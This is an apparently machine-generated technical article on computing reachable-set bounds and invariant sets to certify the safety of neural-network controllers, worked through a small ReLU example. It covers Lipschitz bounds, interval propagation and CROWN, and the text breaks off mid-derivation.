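# Reachable-Set Bounds for Neural Network Outputs in the Safety Certification of Learned Controllers

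## Learned controllers, reachable sets and safety certificates

A controller turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. For example, cruise control measures a car's speed and sets the throttle. Engineers traditionally wrote such rules as formulas. A learned controller is a neural network trained on data to do the same job, and nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave in situations outside that data. One way to address this is to compute a reachable-set bound, which is a region certain to contain every output the network can produce from a given region of inputs, and check it against a safety requirement. If the check succeeds, the result is a safety certificate, a mathematical proof, usually produced by computer, that a stated property holds for a stated model. This certificate is separate from a regulator's approval of the finished machine.

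Learned controllers need proof of safety because of the way they fail. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists the known weaknesses: the networks are hard to interpret, they often behave poorly in conditions unlike their training data, and small, deliberately chosen input disturbances can cause them to err.

### The plant, the controller and the loop between them

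Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that settles, together with the commands it receives, what it does next. For a car following another car, the two positions and two speeds might do. The controller sends the plant an action, u. If time advances in steps, the plant is a function f that gives the next state, x⁺:

x⁺ = f(x, u)

A controller that reads the state is also a function, u = c(x). Connecting the two makes a closed loop, in which each action affects the state the controller sees next:

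x⁺ = f(x, c(x)) = g(x)

From here on, g stands for the whole loop. Real loops have a few more components. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) studies a loop in which sensors pass on a measured output y = h(x), which may leave out part of the state. At fixed sampling instants, the network receives y and a reference signal, such as a desired speed, and it holds its command constant until the next instant. The literature calls such loops "neural network control systems" and "neural feedback loops", among other names (*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

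A network can also model the plant. When the physics is too complicated or too poorly understood to write down f, engineers record the plant's behaviour and train a network, called a learned model, to predict the next state or output from the current state and action. A proof that uses a learned model applies to the plant only if it accounts for a bound on the model's error.

A proof about the controller alone does not show that the closed loop is safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give an example from aircraft collision avoidance. Much earlier work had tried to prove statements such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn". That statement covers a single run of the network. Even if it is true, the aircraft can still collide if the turn is too slow or the network changes its advice a second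 later.

### How a ReLU network computes its output

Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU to the total. For an input vector x, a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b outputs ReLU(Wx + b), which becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that the controller can send negative commands.

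A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together. Each neuron is either active, meaning its total is positive and the ReLU copies it, or inactive, meaning the ReLU outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant. But a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons. Each network in Bak and Tran's aircraft system has six layers of 50 neurons, which makes 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. Most of these patterns may be impossible for a given region of inputs, but that has to be proved.

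The smallest useful example has two hidden neurons, and it will serve throughout. The plant and controller are

x⁺ = 0.9x + u,  u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

where x is a single number. If x is positive, the second ReLU outputs zero and u = −0.5x. If x is negative, the first outputs zero and the second outputs −x, so u = 0.5·(−x), which is again −0.5x. At x = 0 both vanish. The controller is therefore u = −0.5x everywhere, and the closed loop is

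x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.5x = 0.4x

Every step shrinks the state to 40% of its previous size, which a person can show with a line of algebra. A verifier, a program that tries to prove properties of networks, receives only the weights (1 and −1 into the hidden neurons, −0.5 and 0.5 out of them) and the plant equation. It has to derive from these that the two halves form one straight line and that the action always opposes the state.

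### Reachable sets

Let X be a set of starting states. The one-step reachable set is the set of all states the loop can be in one step later:

g(X) = {g(x) : x in X}

Applying g again gives the two-step reachable set g(g(X)), and k applications give the k-step reachable set, gᵏ(X). In the example, where x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the one-step set is [−0.4, 0.4] and the three-step set is [−0.064, 0.064]. To claim that a system stays safe throughout a period, we need the union of the reachable sets for all the steps in it, because a state can leave the safe region at step three and return by step five.

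The word "output" can refer to several things in a control loop. The controller's reachable set is a set of actions, which in the example is the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. The loop's reachable set is a set of states. If the sensors measure only part of the state, there is also a reachable set of measured outputs, which can look safe while an unmeasured quantity grows without bound. This can't happen in the example, because the controller receives x itself. When the network is a learned model rather than a controller, its output is the predicted next state or measurement, so the same calculation bounds predictions instead of actions.

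### The enclosure rule

Finding the exact reachable set of a sizeable network usually takes too much computation, so programs instead compute an enclosure, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. The whole subject depends on a rule that Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) state as the first lemma of *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*. R denotes the true reachable set, E an enclosure of it and U the set of unsafe outcomes.

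If E and U have no point in common, the system is safe.

Every point of R lies in E, and E and U have no points in common, so R and U have none in common either.

If E does overlap U, nothing follows about safety, because the overlap may consist entirely of points that the system never reaches. Suppose that in the example the safe states are those within distance 1 of zero, and that the loop can start at any of them. An enclosure of [−0.6, 0.6] proves that the next state is safe, even though it is 1.5 times as wide as necessary. Now suppose a program bounds the two terms of the plant equation separately. The term 0.9x lies between −0.9 and 0.9 and the action u between −0.5 and 0.5, so their sum lies between −1.4 and 1.4. This enclosure is correct, but it ignores the fact that u always has the opposite sign to x. It therefore includes unsafe states that the loop never reaches, and cannot prove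 that the next state is safe.

A verifier can therefore return "proved", "counterexample found" or "unknown". To return "counterexample found", it needs an actual input that leads to an unsafe output; an enclosure that extends outside the safe set is not enough. The algorithm in the 2017 paper already works this way. It runs the network on a grid of inputs and returns UNSAFE if any output is unsafe. Otherwise, it computes an enclosure and returns SAFE if the enclosure avoids the unsafe set, or UNCERTAIN if it does not.

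The field's annual competition still scores tools in these terms. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools contradict each other, the one that claims a violation has to produce the offending input. This rule is reasonable because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while a proof over infinitely many inputs has no such quick test. A method is sound if its "proved" answers are always true, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches either a proof or a counterexample.

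### Why testing cannot replace the proof

Simulating the system many times, the obvious alternative, can miss regions of the state space, partly because the space is so large. In a system with six state variables, a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills one millionth of the space. A million random samples have about a 37% chance of missing such a region.

Bak and Tran's aircraft study shows the same effect in a serious design. The system is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn when another aircraft comes near. It uses 45 ReLU networks in place of a lookup table about a thousand times their size. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and a second aircraft that flies straight, and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. Batches averaged 17.07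 near mid-air collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were at different altitudes and converging. The second average amounts to seven near mid-air collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none, and a team that had run only one batch would very probably have seen none.

A search over sets of states, working backwards from collisions, usually found a real collision in under a minute. It also found kinds of collision that the random runs did not. In the converging case, the system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any collision found by the random runs. When Bak and Tran confined the set-based search to speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found a collision at 964.

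Testers can improve on blind sampling with falsification, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as a deliberate search for an input that violates the requirement. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but it can fail even on small networks. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small image-style and general-purpose classifiers to misbehave at chosen points and nowhere else that an attack could find. They kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, all of which a gradient-based search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each had failed to find. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network handled correctly. These networks were built to be difficult, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such counterexamples, but they show that a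 strong search can miss counterexamples that exist.

### The early work of Xiang, Tran and Johnson

Sampling a network's outputs gives no information about its behaviour between the sampled inputs. Xiang and colleagues (2017) bound that behaviour using maximum sensitivity, the furthest the output can move when the input moves by at most δ from a given point. Their method divides the input region into small boxes of radius δ, runs the network once at the centre of each box, and draws a box around each result, with its size set by the maximum sensitivity. Together these output boxes enclose the reachable set. The method requires only that the activation function never decreases, which is true of ReLU and most alternatives.

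Their test case was a network with five hidden neurons that predicts the position of the tip of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. The training data covered angles from 75 to 105 degrees, but the safety requirement covered 60 to 120 degrees, including a buffer zone with no training data. With δ = 0.05 radians, the enclosure extended beyond the safe region, so the method returned "uncertain". They then ran 5,000 random simulations, all of them safe, and pointed out that these could not prove the property. With δ = 0.02, the enclosure fitted inside the safe region and the method proved the property. Halving δ multiplies the number of boxes by four for two inputs and by 1,024 for ten, so the method in this form suits only networks with few inputs.

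Later the same year, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) computed the exact reachable set in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*. Their method examines each layer's patterns of active and inactive neurons and gives the reachable set as a union of polyhedra, regions with flat faces. Because this set contains only reachable outputs, any overlap with the unsafe set proves that the network is unsafe. But the number of patterns to examine can double with each extra neuron in a layer. The 2020 paper returned to boxes and used simulations to decide where to cut finely, which gave the same result on the robot arm with about 3% of the computation. It also put the network in a closed loop with a plant described by differential equations and applied the enclosure rule to the loop's states over a whole period of time.

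Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*, consider networks that predict a system's next state from a window of past states and inputs. They compute an enclosure of the network's possible outputs, then feed it back in as part of the input region for the next step, which gives an enclosure for every later step. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons on 4,001 recorded positions of a magnet floating above an electromagnet, to predict its position from the previous position and the current in the coil. They computed enclosures up to 50 steps ahead for any starting position between 4 and 5 millimetres and any current between 0.1 and 1.1 amperes. Dividing each input range into 20 parts instead of five took about ten times as long, roughly half a second, but kept the lower edge of the enclosure steady near 0.7,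 whereas the coarser version sank towards 0.6. All 200 random trajectories stayed inside the enclosures. They did not assess whether the magnet was safe because they did not specify which positions would count as safe.

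## Choosing the safe output set and why it is usually a ball

An engineer has to decide what counts as safe before any computation starts. This means choosing an input set containing the states the guarantee should cover, a safe output set that must contain every resulting output, and a centre around which to build both sets.

### Where the sets come from

The safe output set depends on what the network produces. If it produces actions, the safe set is the range of the motors or valves, which is easy to enforce in a ReLU network. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, show that two extra ReLU layers can clip a controller's actions to any fixed range in every state, without changing actions already inside it.

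Safe sets of states take more thought, starting with physical limits such as the end of a track or the tilt from which a drone can no longer recover. The centre is usually the set point, the state that the controller should hold, such as a pole standing upright. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for safe sets for finished controllers, as an authority would have to when a vendor submits one for certification. They rely on domain experts for the centre and for a preferred range in each state variable. For a cart that balances a pole, the experts put the centre at zero and chose ranges of ±0.35 metres for the cart's position, ±1.0 metre per second for its velocity, ±0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) for the pole's angle and ±1.6 radians per second for its rotation. If the physical limits already form a box, Song and colleagues suggest using its centre and half its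 edge lengths.

### Practical reasons for a ball

A ball is the set of all points within a distance r of a centre c, written {x : ‖x − c‖ ≤ r}. Here ‖·‖ is a norm, a rule for measuring length.

One reason to choose a ball is that a learned model has data only around states where the machine has already operated. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, describe the usual practice as keeping the system inside a trusted domain, typically a bounded region around the training data. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, build such a domain from balls of equal radius, one around each training point they keep, and bound the model's error throughout the domain.

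They tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor whose training data covered positions within 1 unit of the origin along each axis and angles within 9 degrees. When their planner kept to the trusted domain, the aircraft's worst deviation from its planned path averaged 0.003. With a planner that ignored the domain, the average was 10.6. Switching off the feedback correction reduced this to 4.3, because corrections computed from a bad model had increased the deviation. The second planner also skipped a check that a feedback correction existed at each step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving the trusted domain.

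The trusted region can expand as the learner collects data, as it did in a cart-and-pole experiment in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In each of the first five training rounds, it still lay inside the region where the model's average prediction error was below 0.01.

Physical limits also tend to be maximum distances from a set point, such as half a metre from the hovering position or two degrees from the target temperature. A ball expresses such a limit directly, and checking whether a state is inside it takes one inequality.

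Finally, error radii add, so if the predicted next state lies within 0.6 of the centre and the true next state lies within 0.1 of the prediction, the true state lies within 0.7 of the centre. Knuth and colleagues use this in reverse. They shrink the trusted domain by the model error ε and require every prediction to land in the smaller set, so that the real system lands in the original one. Song and colleagues similarly allow for motion between control instants by adding a small box of possible deviations to the set they have proved.

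### One step that covers all time

The main reason to choose a ball is that a proof about one step can cover every later step. Let B be a ball and g the closed-loop map, and suppose that g maps every point of B into B. A state that starts in B is then still in B after one step, and by induction it never leaves, so B is an invariant set. Song and colleagues prove this in one line by treating the state after one step as a new starting state.

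The argument works for any shape, but it requires the input set and the safe set to be the same. In the running example, the loop maps [−1, 1] to [−0.4, 0.4], so [−1, 1] is invariant. Any enclosure of the next states that fits inside [−1, 1] is enough to prove this.

An invariant ball also encloses the reachable sets of all future steps at once. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) states that any invariant set containing the initial states over-approximates everything reachable from them. The paper also treats systems whose analysis holds only within a "working region", where the enclosure is valid until the trajectory leaves the region. If the invariant ball lies wholly inside the working region, a trajectory that starts in the ball never leaves the region, so the enclosure is valid at every future step.

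Karg and Lucia's definition of an invariant set also requires the network's actions to stay within the actuator limits throughout the set. Otherwise the proof could depend on a braking force that the motor cannot supply.

### A sufficient condition

A short calculation can sometimes establish invariance. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how much the loop can magnify differences:

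‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the ball.

Take any x in the ball with centre c and radius r. The distance from g(x) to c is at most the distance from g(x) to g(c) plus the distance from g(c) to c. The first of these is at most L‖x − c‖, which is at most Lr. Hence

‖g(x) − c‖ ≤ Lr + ‖g(c) − c‖,

and the next state is certain to lie in the ball if

‖g(c) − c‖ + Lr ≤ r.

The first term is the distance the centre moves in one step, and the second is the farthest the ball can spread around the moved centre. If L is below 1, the condition becomes r ≥ ‖g(c) − c‖ / (1 − L). If L is above 1, no radius satisfies it.

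In the running example, the loop leaves the centre c = 0 fixed and L = 0.4, so every radius passes. If an engineer misjudges the set point and centres the ball at 0.3, the loop moves the centre to 0.12, a distance of 0.18, so the radius must be at least 0.18/(1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The smallest ball that passes is then [0, 0.6], which has the true resting point, zero, as an endpoint.

If g is a learned model of the loop and its prediction can differ from the real next state by up to ε, the condition becomes ‖g(c) − c‖ + Lr + ε ≤ r. With c = 0, g(0) = 0, L = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the radius must be at least 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

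Mathematicians use the same reasoning to prove by computer that an equation has a solution. *Rigorous computer-assisted bounds on the period doubling renormalisation fixed point and eigenfunctions* (2020) uses a ball whose points are functions. The proof bounds how far the map moves an approximate solution, uses a radius larger than that movement, and bounds the map's derivative to show that the map sends the ball into itself.

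A bound on L below 1 gives more than invariance. By Banach's contraction theorem, which *Economic Networks* (2022) states in full, a map with L < 1 that sends a closed set into itself has exactly one fixed point x* there, and

‖xₖ − x*‖ ≤ Lᵏ‖x₀ − x*‖,

where xₖ is the state after k steps. With L = 0.4, five steps cut the distance to about 1% of its starting value.

Finding a small enough L is difficult. For instance, treating the two terms of the example's plant equation separately gives L = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is too large to prove anything. Good estimates are even harder to get for large networks, so engineers often check the containment directly instead. Song and colleagues give a verifier the same box as both the input set and the safe output set, and a "true" answer proves that the box is invariant.

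### Euclidean balls, boxes and ellipsoids

The shape of a ball depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), gives a round ball. The maximum norm, which is the largest |xᵢ|, gives a box with equal sides. An ellipsoid is a Euclidean ball in stretched and possibly rotated coordinates.

Boxes suit limits that apply to each variable separately. The TORA benchmark, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, has the box [−2, 2]⁴ as its safe set. Boxes also suit verification software. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that this widely used verifier accepts only boxes as input domains, although control theory more naturally produces ellipsoids and other curved sets.

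A box is a poor substitute for a round ball when there are many variables. The corners of a box with half-width r lie at a Euclidean distance of r√n from the centre. For the 12 state variables of a typical drone model, this distance is 3.46r, and the ball of radius r fills only about 0.03% of the box. If a condition is checked over the whole box, nearly all of the region checked lies outside the ball, where the condition may well be false. Li and colleagues warn that this approach is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. They instead rewrite "if ‖x‖ ≤ 1, then the condition holds" as "either ‖x‖ > 1 or the condition holds". The verifier can check the second form over the surrounding box because points outside the ball satisfy it automatically.

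If an enclosure keeps each of the n output coordinates within r of the centre, it guarantees only that the output is within a Euclidean distance of r√n. With 12 outputs, a box needs a half-width of at most about 0.29r to guarantee a Euclidean distance of r.

Both kinds of ball need variables in comparable units. A Euclidean distance that adds squared metres to squared radians has no physical meaning, and changing from radians to degrees would change the ball. In the cart-and-pole example, an unscaled ball of radius 0.35 would cover the cart's full permitted range but let the pole tilt by 20 degrees, more than three times what the experts wanted. A radius of 0.1 would correct the tilt limit but confine the cart to less than a third of its range. The usual solution is to subtract the centre from each variable and divide by the largest permitted deviation, so that every variable runs from −1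 to 1. The maximum-norm ball of radius 1 then matches the experts' box exactly.

Scaling changes a box's side lengths, but the box may still be the wrong shape. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, report that boxes are unsuitable in many applications and that a linear change of coordinates, which produces slanted boxes, can greatly improve results. Song and colleagues go further and train an invertible neural network to bend the state space until a plain cube becomes invariant. Their method succeeded for all 45 controllers they tried: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for the cart and pole, and five for a simplified aircraft with six state variables. The method they compared it with found no invariant set for any of these controllers, but it was designed to adjust the controller during the search and could not do so here.

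In the original coordinates, the pendulum and cart sets had between 3.7% and 150% of the volume of the experts' box. The aircraft sets had at most 0.025%, even though they extended about as far as requested in several directions. A box with the median range of each of the six variables has a volume of 4.2, while the median set had a volume of 0.012. The sets are evidently thin and slanted or curved, so an ordinary box would describe them very badly.

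### A stable system that leaves its ball

Some well-behaved systems fail the ball test. Consider a loop with two state variables:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂,  x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂

Its matrix is A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]. Each variable halves at every step, but x₁ also gains twice the previous value of x₂, so x₁ can grow at first. Every trajectory still converges to zero. The trajectory from (0, 1), on the edge of the unit ball, is as follows.

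| Step | State | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.02 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 1.51 |
| 4 | (1, 0.063) | 1.002 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.031) | 0.63 |

The unit ball is not invariant. No other radius helps, because the loop is linear and a larger ball fails in the same proportion.

The ellipsoid x₁²/16 + x₂² ≤ 1 works. With z₁ = x₁/4 and z₂ = x₂, it becomes the unit disc, and the loop becomes z₁⁺ = 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ and z₂⁺ = 0.5z₂. In these coordinates, each step multiplies every length by at most 0.809, so the sufficient condition holds with L = 0.809 and a fixed centre. A box with half-widths w and 1 is also invariant when 0.5w + 2 ≤ w, which means w ≥ 4.

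The unit ball lies inside the ellipsoid, so every state that starts in the ball stays in the ellipsoid forever. The norm of A⁵, the largest factor by which five steps can stretch any starting state, is about 0.63, so every state that starts in the ball is back inside it at step 5. The norm of A⁴ is 1.004, slightly too large to guarantee a return at step 4.

Whether the excursion matters depends on the plant. If the physical limit is the unit circle, (0, 1) is an unsafe starting state whatever the norm. The engineer has to shrink the ellipsoid until it fits inside the circle, which leaves half-axes of 1 and 0.25. This excludes some safe starting states, such as (0, 0.48), from which the trajectory stays within 0.99 of the origin.

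Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, call this kind of loss a shape mismatch. Ellipsoids commonly come from quadratic Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that fall along every trajectory, and an ellipsoid cannot fill a safe region of a different shape. Richards and colleagues therefore train a neural network as the Lyapunov function, so that its level sets can take the shape of the region. Ellipsoids are still a convenient starting point, and *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) obtains an ellipsoid as its first safe region by approximating the system near its resting point with a linear one.

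### What an invariant ball leaves unproved

The set of safe states may have many holes, which a ball cannot represent. For example, a drone that provably stays within two metres of its hovering position can still hit a post one metre away. Knuth and colleagues therefore check separately that the whole ball of radius ε around each planned state is free of collisions. For the quadrotor, they enclose the aircraft in a sphere and test it against box-shaped obstacles. For a seven-jointed robot arm, they only sample positions within the ball, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the rest of the ball is collision-free.

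Keeping the state in a ball also does not guarantee that it converges. If the controller in the running example were u = −1.9x instead of −0.5x, the loop would be x⁺ = −x. Every interval centred on zero would be invariant, but any nonzero state would alternate between x and −x forever. Banach's theorem does not apply because L is exactly 1. A verifier's direct proof that a ball maps into itself does not bound L, so it does not establish convergence.

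Karg and Lucia encountered a milder form of the problem. They trained a small network to imitate an optimal controller for a two-state plant, and it brought the state close to the set point but not onto it. After they adjusted the last layer, the trajectories looked almost the same but converged to the set point. To prove convergence, they had to show more than invariance. They showed that every state in the large invariant set enters, within six steps, a smaller invariant set in which the network acts as a stable linear controller.

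A loop that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can still converge too slowly to be useful. For example, x⁺ = 0.999x satisfies it for every radius but takes about 700 steps to halve an error.

### Choosing the radius

A ball can be too small as well as too large. To see both limits, add a cubic term and a disturbance w to the running example:

x⁺ = 0.4x + 0.1x³ + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

If the current state is in [−r, r], the next state can lie up to 0.4r + 0.1r³ + 0.1 from zero. This distance is no more than r when r is between about 0.17 and 2.36. For smaller r, the disturbance can push the state out of the ball faster than the controller brings it back. For larger r, the cubic term dominates and states near the edge move outwards. The Lipschitz condition is stricter because it applies the steepest slope in the ball, 0.4 + 0.3r², across the whole ball. It proves invariance only up to a radius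 of about 1.32.

A radius can be too large even when the proof still holds. The ball may extend past a physical limit, so that invariance no longer implies safety. It may also include states for which the model has no data, where the proof applies to a model that does not resemble the plant. A small radius keeps the ball where the model is accurate but covers few starting states, and Song and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only to a system that starts inside the set.

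Staying close to the data limits robots that have little of it. Srinivasan and colleagues note that such robots sometimes have to work outside their data for a while. Their method allows this and replaces the fixed error ball with an ellipsoid that changes with state and action, growing where data are scarce. The guarantee then holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Within these limits, engineers can search for the largest set that passes. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) starts its certificate from an ellipsoid, trains the controller and certificate together, and then finds the size by bisection, checking one size at a time with a verifier and halving the remaining range after each check. Such a search needs care at the lower end because, as the cubic example shows, a failure at radius 0.1 does not mean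 that radius 1 will fail.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates, from inside and outside, the largest set of states from which permitted actions can keep the system within its limits forever, without fixing the set's shape in advance. The plant model combines known physics with a neural network correction. Any invariant ball that respects the same limits must fit inside this set, so an engineer can use the outer approximation to rule out a radius that no controller could achieve for that model.

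## Bounding the network's output over one time step

Once the input set and the safe set are fixed, a program has to compute an enclosure, a set that contains every state the loop can reach in one step. The available methods range from multiplying a few numbers to listing every linear piece of the network. The running example is small enough to try them all by hand. Its input set is [−1, 1] and its true one-step set is [−0.4, 0.4]. An enclosure proves that [−1, 1] is invariant if it lies within [−1, 1].

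### Products of layer norms

A Lipschitz constant L encloses the outputs from a ball of radius r in a ball of radius Lr. The cheapest way to find a valid L is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. A layer's weight matrix W can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm σ(W), which is its largest singular value, and ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. A network with N layers therefore satisfies

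L ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_N).

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this product as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks. It is popular because power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, finds each factor with little computation.

In the running example, the weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, with norm √2, and the weights out of them are −0.5 and 0.5, with norm √0.5. The product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 for the controller, although its true constant is 0.5. Adding 0.9 for the plant gives L = 1.9 and the enclosure [−1.9, 1.9], which does not prove that the system is safe.

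The factor of two arises because the product relies only on the fact that the activation function does not stretch distances, which is also true of the identity function. If the identity function replaced ReLU, the same weights would give u = −0.5x + 0.5·(−x) = −x, for which 1 is the correct constant.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. LipSDP finds a tighter bound by semidefinite programming (optimisation over matrices), using the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. It is accurate but scales poorly with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) builds on LipSDP by breaking its one large problem into a sequence of small ones, so computation time grows only linearly with the number of layers.

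LipSDP cannot improve on 1 for the running example, because it allows both neurons to have slope 1 at once, which no value of x produces. Xu and Sivaranjani also use the input region to narrow each neuron's range of slopes. On [0.2, 1], the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so their slopes are 1 and 0 and the controller's constant is 0.5. On [−1, 1], both neurons can switch, so the narrowing does not help. Xu and Sivaranjani found that for very small input regions their bound is close to the norm of the network's derivative at the centre.

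A more basic weakness is that L has no sign. It limits how far the action can move but not in which direction, and a feedback controller works by pushing against the state. One remedy is to bound the slope of the whole loop before taking its absolute value. If s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons, the slope of the loop is 0.9 − 0.5(s₁ + s₂). Each s is between 0 and 1, so the slope of the loop is between −0.1 and 0.9. Its absolute value is therefore at most 0.9, which is below 1 and so proves both invariance and convergence. This calculation uses no more information about the neurons than LipSDP does, but it combines the plant and the controller earlier.

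### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. If a layer has weight matrix W and bias b, and its inputs have centres c and half-widths d, then its outputs before the activation have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|d, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Applying ReLU to the two ends of each interval gives the bounds after the activation. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

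The resulting bound is never looser than a product of layer norms if both use the maximum norm, because no entry of |W|d can exceed the norm of W times the largest half-width. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) similarly proves that, for functions in general, the tightest possible interval bounds are never wider than the function's Lipschitz constant allows.

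In the running example, both hidden neurons receive inputs in [−1, 1] and produce outputs h₁ and h₂ in [0, 1]. The action −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ therefore lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is the controller's exact range. Adding the range of 0.9x gives [−1.4, 1.4], the same inconclusive enclosure as in the first section.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact controller range partly by luck. It includes the case where h₁ and h₂ both equal 1, although at least one of them is always zero. The bound is still exact here because the extreme actions occur when one neuron outputs 1 and the other 0, which does happen in the network. If both output weights were 0.5, the controller would compute 0.5|x|, which has a true range of [0, 0.5], but interval arithmetic would give [0, 1].

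The way a formula is written can change the interval bounds computed from it. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate this with (x₁ + x₂)², where both variables lie in [−1, 1]. Squaring the interval for the sum gives the correct range, [0, 4]. Expanding the formula to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and adding the intervals for the three terms gives [−2, 4], which includes negative values that no square can take.

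These losses compound with depth. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested how much brightness and contrast could change before it was no longer possible to prove that a digit classifier's answer stayed the same. The classifier had six hidden layers of 200 neurons. Intervals could not certify any of 60 test digits for any nonzero change. When only the contrast varied, by up to 30%, a method that tracked the shared input certified the full range for 58 of them.

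### Why exact controller bounds are not enough

The enclosure [−1.4, 1.4] fails even though the controller's range is exact and cannot be tightened. The upper end, 1.4, combines the plant term at x = 1 with the action at x = −1.

Jafarpour and colleagues call this the input-output approach and explain that it in effect treats the controller as an adversary, because at every state the calculation allows the worst action the controller could take at any state. Zhang and Xu, in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, warn of the same problem when adding separately computed sets of plant and controller terms, even when each set is exact.

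A bound on the controller alone is still enough to check that commands stay within a motor's limits. It can also work when the plant is strongly stable. For example, if the plant were x⁺ = 0.4x + u, the separate intervals would add up to [−0.9, 0.9], which lies inside the safe set. The plant in the running example moves slowly towards zero by itself, but the range of possible actions is too wide to treat as a disturbance.

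The alternative is to bound the closed loop as one function. Jafarpour and colleagues combine bounds on the plant's derivatives with linear bounds on the network, so that the terms in x can cancel before the program computes a range. They applied the method to a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables in total.

### Linear relaxation with backward substitution

CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, replaces each neuron with two straight lines, one below its output and one above it. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input z (u is not the control action here). If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and both lines are z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and both lines are zero. A neuron with l < 0 < u is called unstable, and its output satisfies

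αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α in [0, 1].

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line, αz, is valid for every α between 0 and 1 because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative.

The program works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes the neurons' inputs in terms of the previous layer, collects the coefficients and repeats until the bound depends only on the network's input. For a lower bound, it reverses the choice of lines.

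In the running example, the next state is

x⁺ = 0.9x − 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

The coefficient of h₁ is negative, so an upper bound needs the lower line, h₁ ≥ αx. The coefficient of h₂ is positive, so it needs the upper line. The input to that neuron is −x, with l = −1 and u = 1, so h₂ ≤ 0.5(1 − x). Substituting both gives

x⁺ ≤ 0.9x − 0.5αx + 0.25 − 0.25x = (0.65 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

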